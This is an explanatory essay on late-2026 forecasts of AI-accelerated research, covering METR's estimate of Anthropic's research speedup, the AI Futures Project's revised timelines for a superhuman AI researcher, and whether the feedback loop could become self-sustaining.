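On 5 November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even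 the group's most aggressive forecast in August gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

They responded by moving their forecasts forward. A *superhuman AI researcher*, in their terms, is roughly a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's forecasts have changed a great deal within a year:

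| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI that writes software almost autonomously in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher around 2030 (Eli Lifland), or an even chance before 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all the forecasters), unless developers deliberately slow down |

The December dates, which the Japanese editor Isshiki reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, were about four years later than those in the group's original scenario. He attributed the delay to limits such as electricity, data centres and chips. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. Three months later they changed those forecasts, and METR's report was the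 biggest single reason. Such large swings are a reason to treat any single year with caution, though they don't show that the latest dates are wrong.

METR's figure is important evidence about the present pace, but it doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI had made progress 1.2 times as fast in May. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is a rapid change. But if the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about six points in that time, close to its recent pace, AI's effect on the speed of progress grew by only

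ln(1.7 / 1.2) / 6 = 0.058

or about 6% per point. With Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop would need about 15% per point to sustain itself if λ = 1, or 9% if λ = 0.6. This is a rough check, and the true figures could fall on either side of the threshold, but a doubled pace and a self-sustaining loop are different things.

AI progress has also accelerated without agents redesigning themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability by April 2026. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step.

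#### How much stronger would the feedback have to be?

The software engineer Ramez Naam has long doubted that machines improving machines would be a radical break. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* recounts Naam's argument that people already use their latest technology to build the next generation. Chip companies, for example, design new chips on computers that run on earlier chips, and this has led to steady progress without an explosion. In September 2026, Naam argued that the feedback in AI research would have to be several times stronger before it could cause an explosion.

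The earlier estimates give some support to "several times". METR's survey of technical workers implied that AI raised research effort by 2% to 4% per index point, so reaching 15% would take feedback roughly four to seven times as strong. But Anthropic staff's own estimate implied 9%, which would need to rise by only about two-thirds. Naam's comparison with chips is weaker evidence, because people still do much of the design work on chips, while Chan and colleagues expect AI, unlike earlier technologies, to replace researchers on a growing share of tasks.

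Others accept the new evidence but not the new dates. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some forecasters are overreacting. Patel predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. Experts agree more on whether an explosion is possible. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 AI experts surveyed in 2025 said automating AI research could lead to one.

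#### Do the forecasts use evidence from self-modifying agents?

None of the forecasting methods that Lifland and colleagues listed in November uses experiments on self-modifying agents. Some extrapolate staff estimates of productivity, the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out, the quality of AI's research judgment, or AI's effect on research per index point. Others use a simple model by Davidson or filter the group's own larger model to match METR's estimates.

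Chan and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as evidence that AI can make training more efficient. But their main text doesn't cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents or GEA, although Clune helped develop the first two. The omission is understandable, because those experiments improve small agents built around existing models, while the forecasts concern whole laboratories that train new models.
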